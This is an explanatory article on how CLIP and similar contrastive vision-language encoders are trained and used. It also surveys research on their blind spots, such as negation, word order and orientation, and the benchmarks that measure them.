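# Blind spots of CLIP and other contrastive vision-language encoders, and how systems built on them inherit the failures

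## What are CLIP and its relatives, and what is built on them?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns text into a list of the same length. Training brings the two lists closer together when the text describes the image and moves them apart when it doesn't, so a program can score how well any caption fits any image by comparing their lists. Google, Meta and several open-source groups have since trained their own models to the same design, and engineers use such models in image generators, chatbots that accept pictures, classifiers and search engines. However, the scores are known to barely change with some differences that people notice at once, such as a "not" in the caption.

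The general name for such a model is a contrastive vision-language encoder, or dual encoder.

### Two encoders and one space

An encoder is a network that converts an input into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and that vector is the input's embedding. In one common size of CLIP the vector has 512 entries. It helps to picture it as an arrow in a space with 512 dimensions. Image arrows and text arrows live in the same space, so it makes sense to ask how nearly an image and a caption point the same way. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the image vector *u* and the text vector *v*:

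$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. CLIP first scales every vector to length 1, so the cosine similarity equals the dot product of the two vectors.

The two encoders exchange no information before this comparison, so each computes its single vector without access to the other's input.

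Before settling on this design, OpenAI's team trained a network to write out the caption of each image (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). It learned to recognise the classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, three times more slowly than a simpler network that predicted only which words the caption contained. The team then replaced word prediction with matching, where the network only has to pick which whole caption belongs to which image, and learning became another four times as efficient. They trained CLIP this way on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet.

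### The contrastive loss

Training proceeds in batches. Take *N* images with their *N* captions, compute the cosine similarity $s_{ij}$ of every image *i* with every caption *j*, and treat each image as a multiple-choice question whose right answer is its own caption:

$$L_{\text{image}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right caption. The temperature τ sets how strongly small differences in similarity affect this probability. A second term, $L_{\text{text}}$, compares each caption with all the images in the same way, with $s_{ji}$ replacing $s_{ij}$ in the denominator. The contrastive loss is the average of the two terms, and training adjusts both encoders to reduce it.

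A batch of three pairs shows the arithmetic. The similarities here are invented:

| | "a dog on a beach" | "a red bicycle" | "a cat on a sofa" |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog photo | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| bicycle photo | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| cat photo | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.30 |

With τ = 0.1, every entry is multiplied by ten, so the dog photo's row becomes 3, 1 and 2. Exponentiating gives 20.1, 2.7 and 7.4, so the right caption has a probability of 20.1/30.2, or 0.67, and contributes −log 0.67, about 0.41, to the loss. The same steps give a probability of 0.94 and a contribution of 0.07 for the bicycle photo, and 0.60 and 0.50 for the cat photo. The mean contribution over the rows is 0.33. Down the columns, the probabilities of the right photo for each caption are 0.57, 0.94 and 0.71, and the mean contribution is 0.32. The loss for the batch is the average of the two means, about 0.32. If all nine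 similarities were equal, the loss would be log 3, or 1.10.

Almost all of the remaining loss comes from the dog and cat pairs. The bicycle pair is already far from both, so the next training step will mostly lower the cat photo's similarity to the dog caption, which is now 0.25.

Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on batches of 32,768 image-text pairs, so each batch had a little over a billion wrong pairings. They also learned the temperature τ during training, starting it at 0.07 and capping the multiplier 1/τ at 100.

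### What comes out of each encoder

The most widely used image encoders are Vision Transformers. A Vision Transformer cuts the image into small squares, turns each square into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers in which each can draw on the others. It outputs one vector per square, called a patch token, and an extra vector, the "class token", that represents the whole image. The CLIP version that takes images of 336 by 336 pixels and cuts them into squares of 14 by 14 produces 24 × 24 = 576 patch tokens. CLIP projects only the class token into the shared space and doesn't use the patch tokens when comparing the image with text (Li, Koh and Du, 2024, *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*).

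That single vector is the pooled vector. The difference between it and the patch tokens matters because some systems built on CLIP receive the pooled vector and others receive the patch tokens. The contrastive loss scores only the pooled vector, so it shapes the patch tokens indirectly, through what they contribute to the pooled vector.

On the text side, a tokenizer splits the caption into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the text encoder produces one vector for each. Each vector depends only on its own token and the tokens before it, so the pooled text vector comes from the end-of-text marker, which follows the whole caption. A system built on the encoder can use the pooled vector, all the token vectors, or both.

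CLIP's text input is limited to 76 tokens according to the 2021 paper, or 77 in later work and the released models. *Long-CLIP* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces the limit to the text encoder's table of position vectors, which has only 77 rows. It also argues that the useful length is much shorter. When tested with progressively longer captions for 200 similar city scenes, CLIP got better at finding the right image up to about 20 tokens and hardly improved after that, which the paper attributes to the short captions in CLIP's training data. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) reports that a bias towards early tokens and the opening summary sentence persists even after training on long captions.

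### Classifying without training examples, and with them

CLIP is best known for zero-shot classification, which means sorting images into classes without any labelled examples of those classes. To tell dogs from cats, the user writes two captions, "A photo of a dog." and "A photo of a cat.", and embeds both. If a new photo's similarities to the captions are 0.27 and 0.23 (invented again, but gaps this small are ordinary), it is classified as a dog. The user can get a probability by multiplying the similarities by 1/τ and comparing the exponentials, as in the loss. At the maximum multiplier of 100, the gap of 0.04 becomes 4, and the probability of dog is 98%. At the multiplier with which training began, about 14, it would have been 64%. The temperature therefore strongly affects the probability but doesn't change which class is chosen.

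The wording of the text also affects accuracy. A bare class name can be ambiguous because, for example, ImageNet uses "crane" for both the bird and the machine. Radford and colleagues found that putting the class name into "A photo of a …" raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points, and averaging the vectors of 80 such templates added another 3.5. In 2021, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% zero-shot, matching ResNet-50, an older network trained on all 1.28 million labelled ImageNet images. Google DeepMind reports a best zero-shot accuracy of 85.0% for SigLIP 2, its own successor to CLIP.

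When labelled examples are available, researchers can also use the vectors to train a linear probe. This is a simple classifier that learns, for each class, one weight per entry of the vector, while the encoder stays frozen. Researchers use probes as classifiers that need little compute to train, and to test whether a vector contains a particular piece of information. Probes can be compared fairly cleanly with zero-shot classifiers, which are also linear and use the caption's vector as the weights. On most of the datasets in the 2021 study, probes trained on all the labels beat zero-shot classification by 10 to 25 points, so the image vectors contained information about the classes that classification with captions did not use.

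Zero-shot and linear-probe accuracy can move in different directions. In *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero (2026) trained CLIP models in 30 combinations of encoder sizes on small datasets of 3 and 12 million pairs. For most image encoders, increasing the text encoder beyond a certain size lowered zero-shot accuracy, while linear-probe accuracy kept rising or levelled off.

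### The relatives

SigLIP, from Google DeepMind, keeps CLIP's two-encoder design but changes the loss. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) replaced the multiple-choice question with a separate yes-or-no decision for every image-caption combination. The batch of three above would yield nine decisions, and the correct answer would be "yes" for three of them.

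SigLIP 2 (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) is the successor to SigLIP and was trained on text in 109 languages. It adds training objectives that act directly on the patch tokens, including captioning and reconstructing the features of hidden patches. The model forms its pooled vectors by attention pooling, a learned weighting of all the tokens, and accepts at most 64 tokens of text.

OpenAI never published how it selected CLIP's training data. MetaCLIP is Meta's reconstruction of that method, and MetaCLIP 2 extends it to many languages. OpenCLIP is an open-source library for training CLIP-style models, and the group LAION has released several large ones.

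DINOv2, also from Meta, is an image encoder trained on images alone, with no captions or text encoder. In methods of this kind, a "student" network receives part of an image and is trained to reproduce the features that a "teacher" network computes from the whole. Like CLIP, DINOv2 produces patch tokens and a pooled vector, but these can't be compared directly with a sentence.

### What people build on them, and what is still current

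Image generators use the text side. A generator of the usual kind starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the vectors of the user's prompt, and in the first popular systems those vectors came from CLIP. That has changed. Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *i1*, describe a move from CLIP to T5, a text-only model from Google, and then to general language models. Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, give the exact encoders for three systems, and *Large Language Models are Universal Reasoners for Visual Generation* (2026) and *Lens* (2026) supply two more:

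| Generator | Year | Text encoder | What it takes from CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | CLIP | token vectors |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 2024 | T5 and two CLIP models | token vectors and both pooled vectors |
| FLUX.1 | 2024 | T5 and CLIP | pooled vector only |
| FLUX.2 (Klein) | 2025 | Qwen3 | nothing |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | Qwen | nothing |
| Lens | 2026 | GPT-OSS | nothing |
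| i1 | 2026 | T5Gemma | nothing |

New generators are therefore moving away from CLIP as their main text encoder, though a CLIP-style encoder can still help. When Zeng and colleagues added a modern one alongside T5Gemma in a test model, the model's scores rose slightly, but they preferred to keep one text encoder and enlarge the layers that connect it to the generator.

Multimodal language models use the image side instead. An image encoder processes the picture, a small "connector" network converts the result into input for a language model, and the language model answers in text. LLaVA-1.5, an open model used in much of the research, joins CLIP to the language model Vicuna through a two-layer connector and passes on all 576 patch tokens. LLaVA-Video uses SigLIP, according to *Combating Textual Noise and Redundancy* (2026). In *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (October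 2026), Harwath, Raj and colleagues still describe a pre-trained encoder plus connector as the standard design, with CLIP and SigLIP as frequent choices. They study two exceptions, Gemma-4 12B and Inkling-Small, which feed patches of raw pixels to the language model. Even in these models, the early layers behave much like a separate encoder. In Gemma-4 12B, the vectors for an image hardly depend on the accompanying text until layer 12 of 48.

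In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) partly answer how much the choice of encoder matters. They joined 70 image encoders to each of three small language models, trained all 210 combinations the same way and averaged the results on eleven benchmarks. Encoders trained with captions took the first 46 places. The best was a SigLIP 2 model at 54.97, and OpenAI's CLIP from 2021 came 25th with 49.76. That gap somewhat overstates the benefit of newer training, because the top model is also larger and works at a higher resolution. The SigLIP 2 model closest to CLIP in size, which also cuts the image into the same number of patches, scored 50.76 with the same language model, only one point above CLIP after four years of better training.

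Classifiers and search engines mostly use the pooled vectors. *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) trains linear probes on frozen CLIP, SigLIP and DINO encoders to catch people who hold a photo or a mask up to a face-recognition camera. A search engine embeds its image collection once, stores the vectors, and returns the images whose vectors are nearest to the query's. On COCO, a collection of everyday photos with captions, Tschannen and colleagues report that a large CLIP model ranks the right photo first for 36.5% of captions, compared with 56.1% for the largest SigLIP 2. Direct evidence of what companies run is scarce, but download counts suggest that the original CLIP is still widely used. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, shows 28.8 million downloads for OpenAI's large CLIP, 2.4 million for a version adapted to fashion and about 830,000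 for a biomedical one.

The encoders also help to train and evaluate other models. In data filtering, a program scores candidate training pairs and keeps the better ones. Tschannen and colleagues trained their smallest SigLIP 2 models partly in this way. They used a larger SigLIP 2 and the small model itself to score each pool of 64,000 pairs, then trained on only half. Researchers also evaluate generated images with the CLIP score, which is based on the cosine similarity between the image and its prompt. Spingarn and colleagues still reported it in June 2026, but as a supplement to their main judge, the multimodal language model Gemma-3. The three benchmarks that Zeng and colleagues used for their controlled experiments also rely on multimodal language models as judges.

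## Which differences in meaning does the text encoder miss?

A search engine that compares pooled vectors can distinguish two captions only if the text encoder gives them different vectors. CLIP often gives nearly the same vector to captions that mean different things, for example when only one of them contains "not". Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023), in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, use the term "erroneous agreement" for cases where two inputs differ in meaning but produce the same output. At least one of the outputs must then be wrong, so researchers can detect the failure without knowing the correct output. The paper's program, MultiMon, searches for such pairs automatically.

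### How MultiMon searches

MultiMon starts with a large collection of captions and computes two similarity scores for every possible pair. The first compares the vectors that CLIP's text encoder produces for the two captions. The second compares their meanings using DistilRoBERTa, a text-only reference model, so the search depends on the accuracy of DistilRoBERTa's scores. MultiMon keeps pairs with a DistilRoBERTa similarity under 0.7 and, of those, passes on the 150 with the highest CLIP similarity.

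The captions "a shelf with a few books" and "a shelf with many books" can enter the list if DistilRoBERTa scores their similarity under 0.7 and CLIP scores it close to 1. GPT-4 then receives the 150 pairs, with a note that an embedding model encodes each pair very similarly, and lists general types of failure. One was that the model may not distinguish quantifiers such as "few", "some" and "many". Finally, GPT-4 uses only that description to write 82 new pairs, such as "a bowl with many apples" and "a bowl with few apples". A new pair counts as a success if its CLIP similarity is above 0.88. The quantifier pairs averaged 0.950, and 98.7% of them succeeded.

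The figure of 0.88 comes from a test on image generators, in which about 65% of the pairs near that similarity led to at least one wrong picture. The limit of 0.7 is deliberately strict, to keep out near-duplicates, but it also excludes many pairs that differ in meaning. Even so, Tong and colleagues collected 2.1 million erroneous agreements from the 616,767 captions of COCO and 34,000 from SNLI, a collection of English sentences.

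GPT-4 named 14 patterns in all. The appendix to a later version of *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* gives the results for each:

| Pattern | Example or description | Mean CLIP similarity | Successful pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | a car "stopping" or "not stopping" | 0.952 | 100% |
| Quantifiers | "many" or "few" apples | 0.950 | 98.7% |
| Time | "opening" or "about to open" a present | 0.924 | 96.2% |
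| Swapped roles | a girl pushing a boy, or the reverse | 0.928 | 91.5% |
| Presence or absence | a sky "with" or "without" clouds | 0.933 | 91.5% |
| Spatial relations | a cat "on top of" or "underneath" a car | 0.930 | 89.6% |
| Subtle differences | a "slightly annoyed" or "furious" person | 0.917 | 86.6% |
| Numbers | "two" or "four" children | 0.906 | 72.0% |
| Near-synonyms | words with similar meanings | 0.887 | 65.9% |
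| Intensity | "light rain" or "a heavy downpour" | 0.887 | 62.5% |
| Who is shown | "man" or "woman" | 0.875 | 62.2% |
| Actions and states | a car "driving" or "parked" | 0.854 | 41.5% |
| Attributes | colour, size and other descriptors | 0.823 | 35.3% |
| Homonyms | words with several meanings | 0.758 | 1.2% |

Tong and colleagues report that 12 of the 14 patterns produce successful pairs at least half the time, and 7 at least three quarters of the time. With GPT-4's descriptions alone, 11 patterns succeed at least half the time. The twelfth is actions and states, for which a description by another language model, Claude, had a success rate of 59.8%.

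The count of 14 is loose because negation overlaps with absence, and quantifiers overlap with numbers. It also depends on the collection, since the pattern about time came only from COCO and the one about numbers only from SNLI. Near-synonyms ought to have similar vectors, so some of the pairs counted as successes aren't failures of CLIP. MultiMon also doesn't check the new pairs against DistilRoBERTa, and the two authors who labelled generated images judged about 9% of the pairs to describe the same picture.

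GPT-4 might also have just repeated CLIP weaknesses described in its training data. To test this, Tong and colleagues gave it the same request without the scraped pairs. It produced only 2 of the 14 patterns, homonyms and subtle differences, and their average success rate was 29.3%. Most of the list therefore came from the scraped pairs.

The table shows only which differences in meaning barely affect the cosine similarity. Two text vectors with a similarity of 0.95 still differ slightly, and that difference can carry information. For instance, in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025), linear probes on text vectors recovered which property belonged to which object with over 80% accuracy.

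### Negation

Negation had the highest success rate in MultiMon's list, and researchers have since studied it in detail. Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, built NegBench, a benchmark of 79,239 examples drawn from photos, videos and chest X-rays. For each ordinary image, they listed things it shows and things it doesn't show but that often occur alongside them, such as a fork missing from a kitchen scene. A language model rephrased most of the captions so they wouldn't all follow the same template.

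One of NegBench's two tasks is retrieval, where the query is an ordinary caption plus a true statement about something absent, such as "There is no fork in the image." On COCO, CLIP ranked the right photo in its top five for 54.8% of the original captions and 48.0% of those with the added statement. The drop is modest because the rest of the caption still describes the photo. A harder version uses pairs of generated images that differ in a single object. On that version, NegCLIP, a CLIP model fine-tuned to be more sensitive to sentence structure, lost 23.0 points when the queries included negation. ConCLIP, which was fine-tuned specifically for negation, lost 18.0.

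The other task is a multiple-choice test in which the model picks the one true caption out of four, so guessing gives 25%. The true caption may affirm something ("This image includes A"), deny something ("This image does not include B") or do both. CLIP scored 39% on COCO, the best result among the models in the main comparison. (An appendix table in the same paper gives 16%, but a later measurement agrees with 39%.) On VOC2007, another collection of labelled photos, CLIP answered 82% of the questions correctly when the true caption was an affirmation, but 3% when it was a denial.

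A score of 3% is far worse than guessing, as one would expect from a model that ignores "not". For a photo of a person with no motorbike, "This image does not include a motorbike" is true and "This image does not include a person" is false. Without the "not", the false caption matches the photo better because it mentions a person, while the true one mentions a motorbike. Alhamoud and colleagues found that most of the models tended to choose captions that negated something visible in the photo, a tendency they call affirmation bias.

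They also embedded 24 sentences affirming each object and 24 denying it, then projected the text vectors onto a plane. CLIP's two groups overlapped, while a text-only sentence encoder separated them. ConCLIP separated denials from affirmations but put the denials of different objects in almost the same place, so "no dog" and "no car" became hard to tell apart.

Newer encoders still handle negation poorly. In *SpaceVLM*, Kazemi Ranjbar, Alhamoud and Ghassemi (2025) measured 29.8% accuracy for SigLIP 2 on the COCO questions, compared with 39.2% for the original CLIP. When the correct caption was a negation, SigLIP 2 scored 9.2%. In medicine the error could be serious. Alhamoud and colleagues asked two medical encoders to choose between a caption saying that an X-ray shows a condition and one saying that it doesn't. Their accuracy was 15.8 and 33.2 points lower than on questions without negation.

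### Attempts to fix negation

Negation is rare in the training data, appearing in at most 0.7% of captions according to an estimate cited in *Not Just What's There* (2026). To add more, Alhamoud and colleagues took about 10 million image-text pairs, had a language model propose absent objects, checked the absences with an object detector, and generated about 70 million captions with negation. After fine-tuning on 30 million of these, CLIP found the right COCO photo in its first five results for 57.8% of the negated queries, up from 48.0%. But fine-tuning on the same images with their original captions raised the figure to 54.5%, so most of the gain did not come from the negated captions.

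The multiple-choice results are better evidence. Accuracy on COCO fell to 34.7% with the original captions and rose to 47.3% with the new ones. Adding the other 40 million captions, which came in sets of one true and three false descriptions, raised accuracy to 54.4% but lowered the retrieval result for negated queries back to 51.9%. In Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues' tests, the fine-tuned model still got only 33.2% right when the true caption was a negative statement.

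Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026), in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, question the retrieval scores. Many COCO photos show a kitchen with no person in it, but NegBench accepts only the one the caption came from. The researchers therefore had a multimodal language model, Qwen3-VL, check whether each retrieved photo fit the rest of the query and then whether the excluded object was absent. The original CLIP's first result passed both checks for 40.3% of the queries, compared with 43.8% for the version fine-tuned on negation and 53.1% for NegCLIP.

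NegCLIP's lead comes almost entirely from the first check. Of the photos that passed it, 85% also passed the second check for CLIP, 86% for NegCLIP and 88% for the version fine-tuned on negation. These shares are high partly because most photos lack any given object.

SpaceVLM takes the work of interpreting "not" away from the text encoder. A small language model splits "a dog but not grass" into two affirmative captions, one about the dog and one about grass. CLIP embeds them as $e_a$ and $e_n$, with an angle θ between them. Around each vector the method draws a region containing everything within an angle α. It then looks for the middle of the area that lies inside the dog region and outside the grass region:

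$$\hat d=\frac{\sin(\alpha+\theta/2)}{\sin\theta}\,e_a-\frac{\sin(\alpha-\theta/2)}{\sin\theta}\,e_n$$

For example, if θ is 30° and α is 20°, the result is 1.15 times the dog vector minus 0.17 times the grass vector. The new vector lies 5° from "dog", on the side away from "grass". The system then ranks images by their similarity to this new vector, as usual.

This simple change raised CLIP's accuracy on the COCO questions from 39.2% to 66.3%, and SigLIP 2's from 29.8% to 63.6%. On VOC2007, CLIP's accuracy rose from 3.0% to 84.2% when the true caption was a denial. CLIP stays unchanged, so queries without negation give the same results. However, Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues had fine-tuned the splitting model on parts of COCO and VOC2007. On video clips, which were not in that fine-tuning data, accuracy on denials rose only from 15.6% to 34.0%.

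SpaceVLM motivates its method with a proof that no single vector can separate images without a cat from images with one, but the proof only rules out a cutoff score above zero between the two groups. A negative cutoff would also work, and a vector pointing away from "cat" could provide one. SpaceVLM's method ends up with a single vector too, so its success suggests that the difficulty lies more in where the text encoder places negated captions than in a lack of suitable places for them.

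The text encoder also shows signs of registering negation internally. *How and where does CLIP process negation?* (Quantmeyer, 2024) traced this processing to particular parts of the network. Sammani and colleagues trained a linear probe to tell 4,000 captions from their negated versions, and by the fourth layer it was right at least 99% of the time. A probe can achieve this by detecting words such as "no", without any information about what they apply to. Still, shifting the text encoder's internal vectors along the direction the probe found raised the share of correct first results on short queries from 44.9% to 54.3%, about the same as fine-tuning on millions of captions.

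Researchers are still working on fixes for CLIP's trouble with negation. *Not Just What's There* adds separate modules to handle negation and leaves CLIP's weights unchanged. *Omni-NegCLIP* (2026) instead fine-tunes the model, and treats text that denies something visible in the image as a separate problem from text that denies something absent from it.

### The first object and the largest object

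Even when a caption is just a list of objects, the text encoder tends to represent the later ones less strongly. In *CLIP Under the Microscope*, Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues (2025) compared the embeddings of captions that named four objects with those of captions that named only one. If all four objects contributed equally, each would be the closest match about 25% of the time. With OpenAI's CLIP, the first object was the closest in 50% of cases, the second in 21%, the third in 14% and the fourth in 7%. The first object was the closest in 64% of cases with a CLIP model trained on LAION's data and in 58% with SigLIP. On real COCO captions, the effect was weaker for OpenAI's model, at 35%, but not for LAION's, at 68%.

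The image encoder has a similar bias towards large objects. Abbasi and colleagues rendered scenes with one large object and three small ones, then compared each scene with pictures of single objects. The large object was the closest match 65% of the time for OpenAI's CLIP and 85% for the LAION model. A large object covers more of the image's patches, and measurements on 8,000 scenes confirmed that the class token draws more heavily on those patches.

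Together, the biases can determine whether CLIP picks the right caption. In one test on the rendered scenes, the true caption began with the largest object, and the false caption began with an object that wasn't in the picture. OpenAI's CLIP picked the true caption 99.6% of the time. When Abbasi and colleagues moved both objects to the end of their captions, accuracy fell to 52.2%.

They think the text bias comes from the image bias. In a sample of 200,000 image-text pairs from LAION, captions usually mentioned the largest object early. Since training pulls the text vector towards the image vector, and the image vector mostly reflects the largest object, the text encoder would learn to give early words more weight. Three further results fit this account:

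- The bias grew steadily as a LAION model went from 2 billion to 10 billion training examples.
- It was stronger when the first object was something large in real life.
- Two sentence encoders trained only on text favoured the last object instead.

They also ruled out the possibility that the encoder favours the first object because each word can draw only on the words before it, as in most CLIP models. A version without that restriction favoured the first object too.

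This evidence supports a link to training on captions, but it doesn't show that the image encoder's bias is the cause. People tend to mention the most important thing first, so a text encoder could learn that early words predict the picture best even if the image encoder treated objects of all sizes equally. Training one model on the original captions and another on captions that list their objects in random order would help separate the two explanations.

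### Harmless rewording and long captions

Changing a query without changing its meaning can also change the search results, which is the opposite of the problem described so far, where captions with different meanings get similar vectors. In *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, Tran and Rossetto (2025) made small changes to 190 queries written for a video-search competition and compared the rankings of about a million video frames before and after. They tested seven CLIP-style models, but not OpenAI's original.

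Tran and Rossetto measure instability on a scale from 0, when two rankings are identical, to 1, when they have nothing in common, with more weight on the top results. The baseline in their statistical model was 0.57. Synonyms and paraphrases changed the results most. Cutting a query down to its keywords also had a large effect, while shuffling those keywords mattered less, which suggests that the models depend more on which words occur than on their order. Even adding a full stop at the end of a query changed the ranking, though it hardly changed the text vector. Tran and Rossetto call this disproportionate change in ranking brittleness. The two most stable models were one fine-tuned to resist character-level changes and one with a large language model as its text encoder.

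A changed ranking isn't necessarily worse. Among a million frames, hundreds may fit a query equally well, and reordering them still counts as instability. The full-stop result also affects how to interpret MultiMon's pairs. Two captions with a similarity of 0.95 may still retrieve different pictures, but those differences need not reflect the difference in meaning.

Long captions are another problem because all their details have to share one vector. The *Long-CLIP* tests described above showed that CLIP gains little from longer text, and its preference for the first object is consistent with this. Abbasi and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why training may not correct the problem. Suppose a caption describes *d* independent details of an image, and both encoders drop the same *k* of them. The matching pair still has a similarity of 1. Similarities to unrelated captions stay close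 to 0 as long as *d* is large, because the remaining details still tell random images apart. The contrastive loss is therefore almost the same as if the encoders had kept every detail.

This holds exactly only as *d* goes to infinity, and it shows that an encoder can drop details without a penalty, not that CLIP does. But it fits the failures above. If a batch contains only one photo of a shelf, the word "shelf" is enough to match the photo to its caption, and the loss hardly changes if the encoder ignores whether the shelf holds few or many books.

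## Which visible differences does the image encoder miss?

The image encoder produces erroneous agreements too. CLIP can give almost the same vector to a photo of a rabbit facing left and one of a rabbit facing right, so a search engine that compares pooled vectors has little basis for returning the one the user asked for. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (Tong et al., 2024) looked for such cases and called two images a "CLIP-blind pair" if CLIP encodes them almost alike despite a clear visual difference.

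### Finding CLIP-blind pairs

The search resembles MultiMon's, but it compares images instead of captions and uses DINOv2 as the reference model. Tong's team computed CLIP and DINOv2 vectors for images from ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics, a collection of web images. They kept pairs whose cosine similarity was above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2. DINOv2 was trained on images alone, so it can preserve differences that captions rarely mention. The method can't find a difference that both encoders miss.

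People then inspected the pairs and turned each difference into a two-choice question. The resulting benchmark, MMVP, tests multimodal language models with 300 questions about 150 pairs. GPT-4 sorted the questions into nine visual patterns, such as orientation and colour.

To test encoders directly, the team also built MMVP-VLM, which replaces the questions with short captions and has 15 image pairs for each pattern, 135 in all. For each caption, the encoder picks the image whose vector is more similar to the caption's. A pair counts as correct only if both picks are right, so random guessing would score 25%.

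OpenAI's ViT-L/14, the large CLIP model used to find the pairs, got 26 of the 135 right, or 19.3%. The score can fall below chance because the two picks aren't independent. The captions share most of their words, so if one image fits those shared words slightly better, the encoder picks it for both captions and gets the pair wrong.

The table gives an example of each pattern and shows how many of the 15 pairs each of three encoders got right. The SigLIP 2 results come from *VITRIX-CLIPIN* (2025). The last column comes from *Guiding Diffusion-based Reconstruction with Contrastive Signals for Balanced Visual Representation* (2026), which retrained the original SigLIP to preserve more detail.

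| Pattern | Example of a difference | OpenAI CLIP (2021) | SigLIP 2 (2025) | Retrained SigLIP (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | a rabbit facing left or right | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Presence of a feature | banana stems visible or not | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| State | a flag blowing or hanging still | 3 | 9 | 11 |
| Count | one wheel or two | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Position | a head resting on the floor or on a carpet | 2 | 1 | 3 |
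| Colour | a dark blue or light blue sky | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| Structure | a school bus with a protruding or flat front | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| Text | a button labelled "OK" or "OK/SELECT" | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Viewpoint | a flower from above or from the side | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| All 135 pairs | | 26 | 48 | 58 |

Tong's team tested ten encoders in 2024. The best, a CLIP-style model called DFN that was trained on carefully filtered data, scored 39.3%. Higher image resolution hardly helped. OpenAI's model rose from 19.3% to 20.0% when the image size went from 224 to 336 pixels. Larger networks and more data clearly helped with only two patterns, colour and state. EVA02 has 5 billion parameters, about twelve times as many as OpenAI's model. It got 10 of 15 pairs right on each of those patterns and at most 5 on any other.

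### How much the scores can show

The pairs are in the test because CLIP failed to separate them. *un²CLIP* (2025) describes the collection as adversarial to the original CLIP model. The 19.3% therefore doesn't measure CLIP's accuracy on ordinary pairs of similar photos, which could be much higher. An equally capable encoder would probably score higher on this test because it would make different mistakes. Some of the lead that newer encoders have over OpenAI's CLIP may therefore come from how the pairs were chosen.

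The low scores of SigLIP 2 and DFN are more informative, since nobody chose the pairs to defeat those models. More evidence comes from SPEC, a benchmark of synthetic images that differ in one property, such as an object's size, position or number. *VITRIX-CLIPIN* reports average SPEC scores of 32.3% for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and 27.3% for SigLIP 2, both close to guessing. The trouble with such differences therefore isn't limited to pairs picked for CLIP's failures.

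MMVP-VLM is also too small for fine comparisons. Each pattern has only 15 pairs, so one pair changes its score by 6.7 points, and an encoder that gets two right could have a true success rate anywhere from about 2% to 40% (a 95% confidence interval). In the table, SigLIP 2 leads the retrained model on structure by two pairs, which could easily be chance. The totals are steadier, but a gap of five pairs is still little evidence that one encoder is better than another.

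Published scores for the same model also differ. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 gets 19.3% in the original paper, 18.5% in *VITRIX-CLIPIN* and 17.8% in *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a difference of one or two pairs. The gap is larger for GenHancer, a method for retraining encoders. *Guiding Diffusion-based Reconstruction with Contrastive Signals for Balanced Visual Representation* lists GenHancer's score with OpenAI's model as 31.8%, a figure taken from earlier work. The extended version of that paper, *When AUC Meets Generative Reconstruction* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026), lists it as 25.2%. This nine-pair difference is larger than many of the improvements reported on this test.

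### Encoders from 2025 and 2026

The newer scores give little sign that ordinary training progress has removed the blind spots. *VITRIX-CLIPIN* tested SigLIP 2 and the original SigLIP at two resolutions. SigLIP 2 scores 35.6% at both, while the original scores 37.8% and 37.0%. SigLIP 2 shows no visible gain, though the difference is too small to show that it is worse.

Most of the higher scores come from encoders that researchers retrained for detail. In GenHancer, un²CLIP and the related method DIVA, a generative model reconstructs an image from the encoder's features, and training adjusts the encoder to improve the reconstruction. If the encoder gave the left-facing and right-facing rabbits the same features, at least one reconstruction would be wrong. *VITRIX-CLIPIN* instead uses pairs of photos from before and after a small edit, each with its own caption, as hard negatives, so the wrong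 caption or image differs from the right one only in the edited detail.

These methods help OpenAI's old encoder most. The edited photos, together with long captions, raised its score from 18.5% to 30.4%, but raised SigLIP 2's only from 35.6% to 36.3%. *Guiding Diffusion-based Reconstruction with Contrastive Signals for Balanced Visual Representation* reports gains from 19.2% to 33.3% for OpenAI's encoder and from 37.8% to 43.0% for SigLIP. The best result in Han and colleagues' November 2026 paper is 41.5%. DFN scored 39.3% in 2024, so the best score overall has improved by only about five pairs in more than two years.

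Many of the pairs that the stronger encoders get right differ in colour or state. Orientation and position remain hard. Across the 2025 and 2026 results of these three papers, no encoder gets more than five of the 15 pairs right on either pattern. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) similarly found, in a separate evaluation, that contrastive encoders struggled more with "left" and "right" than with "on" and "under".

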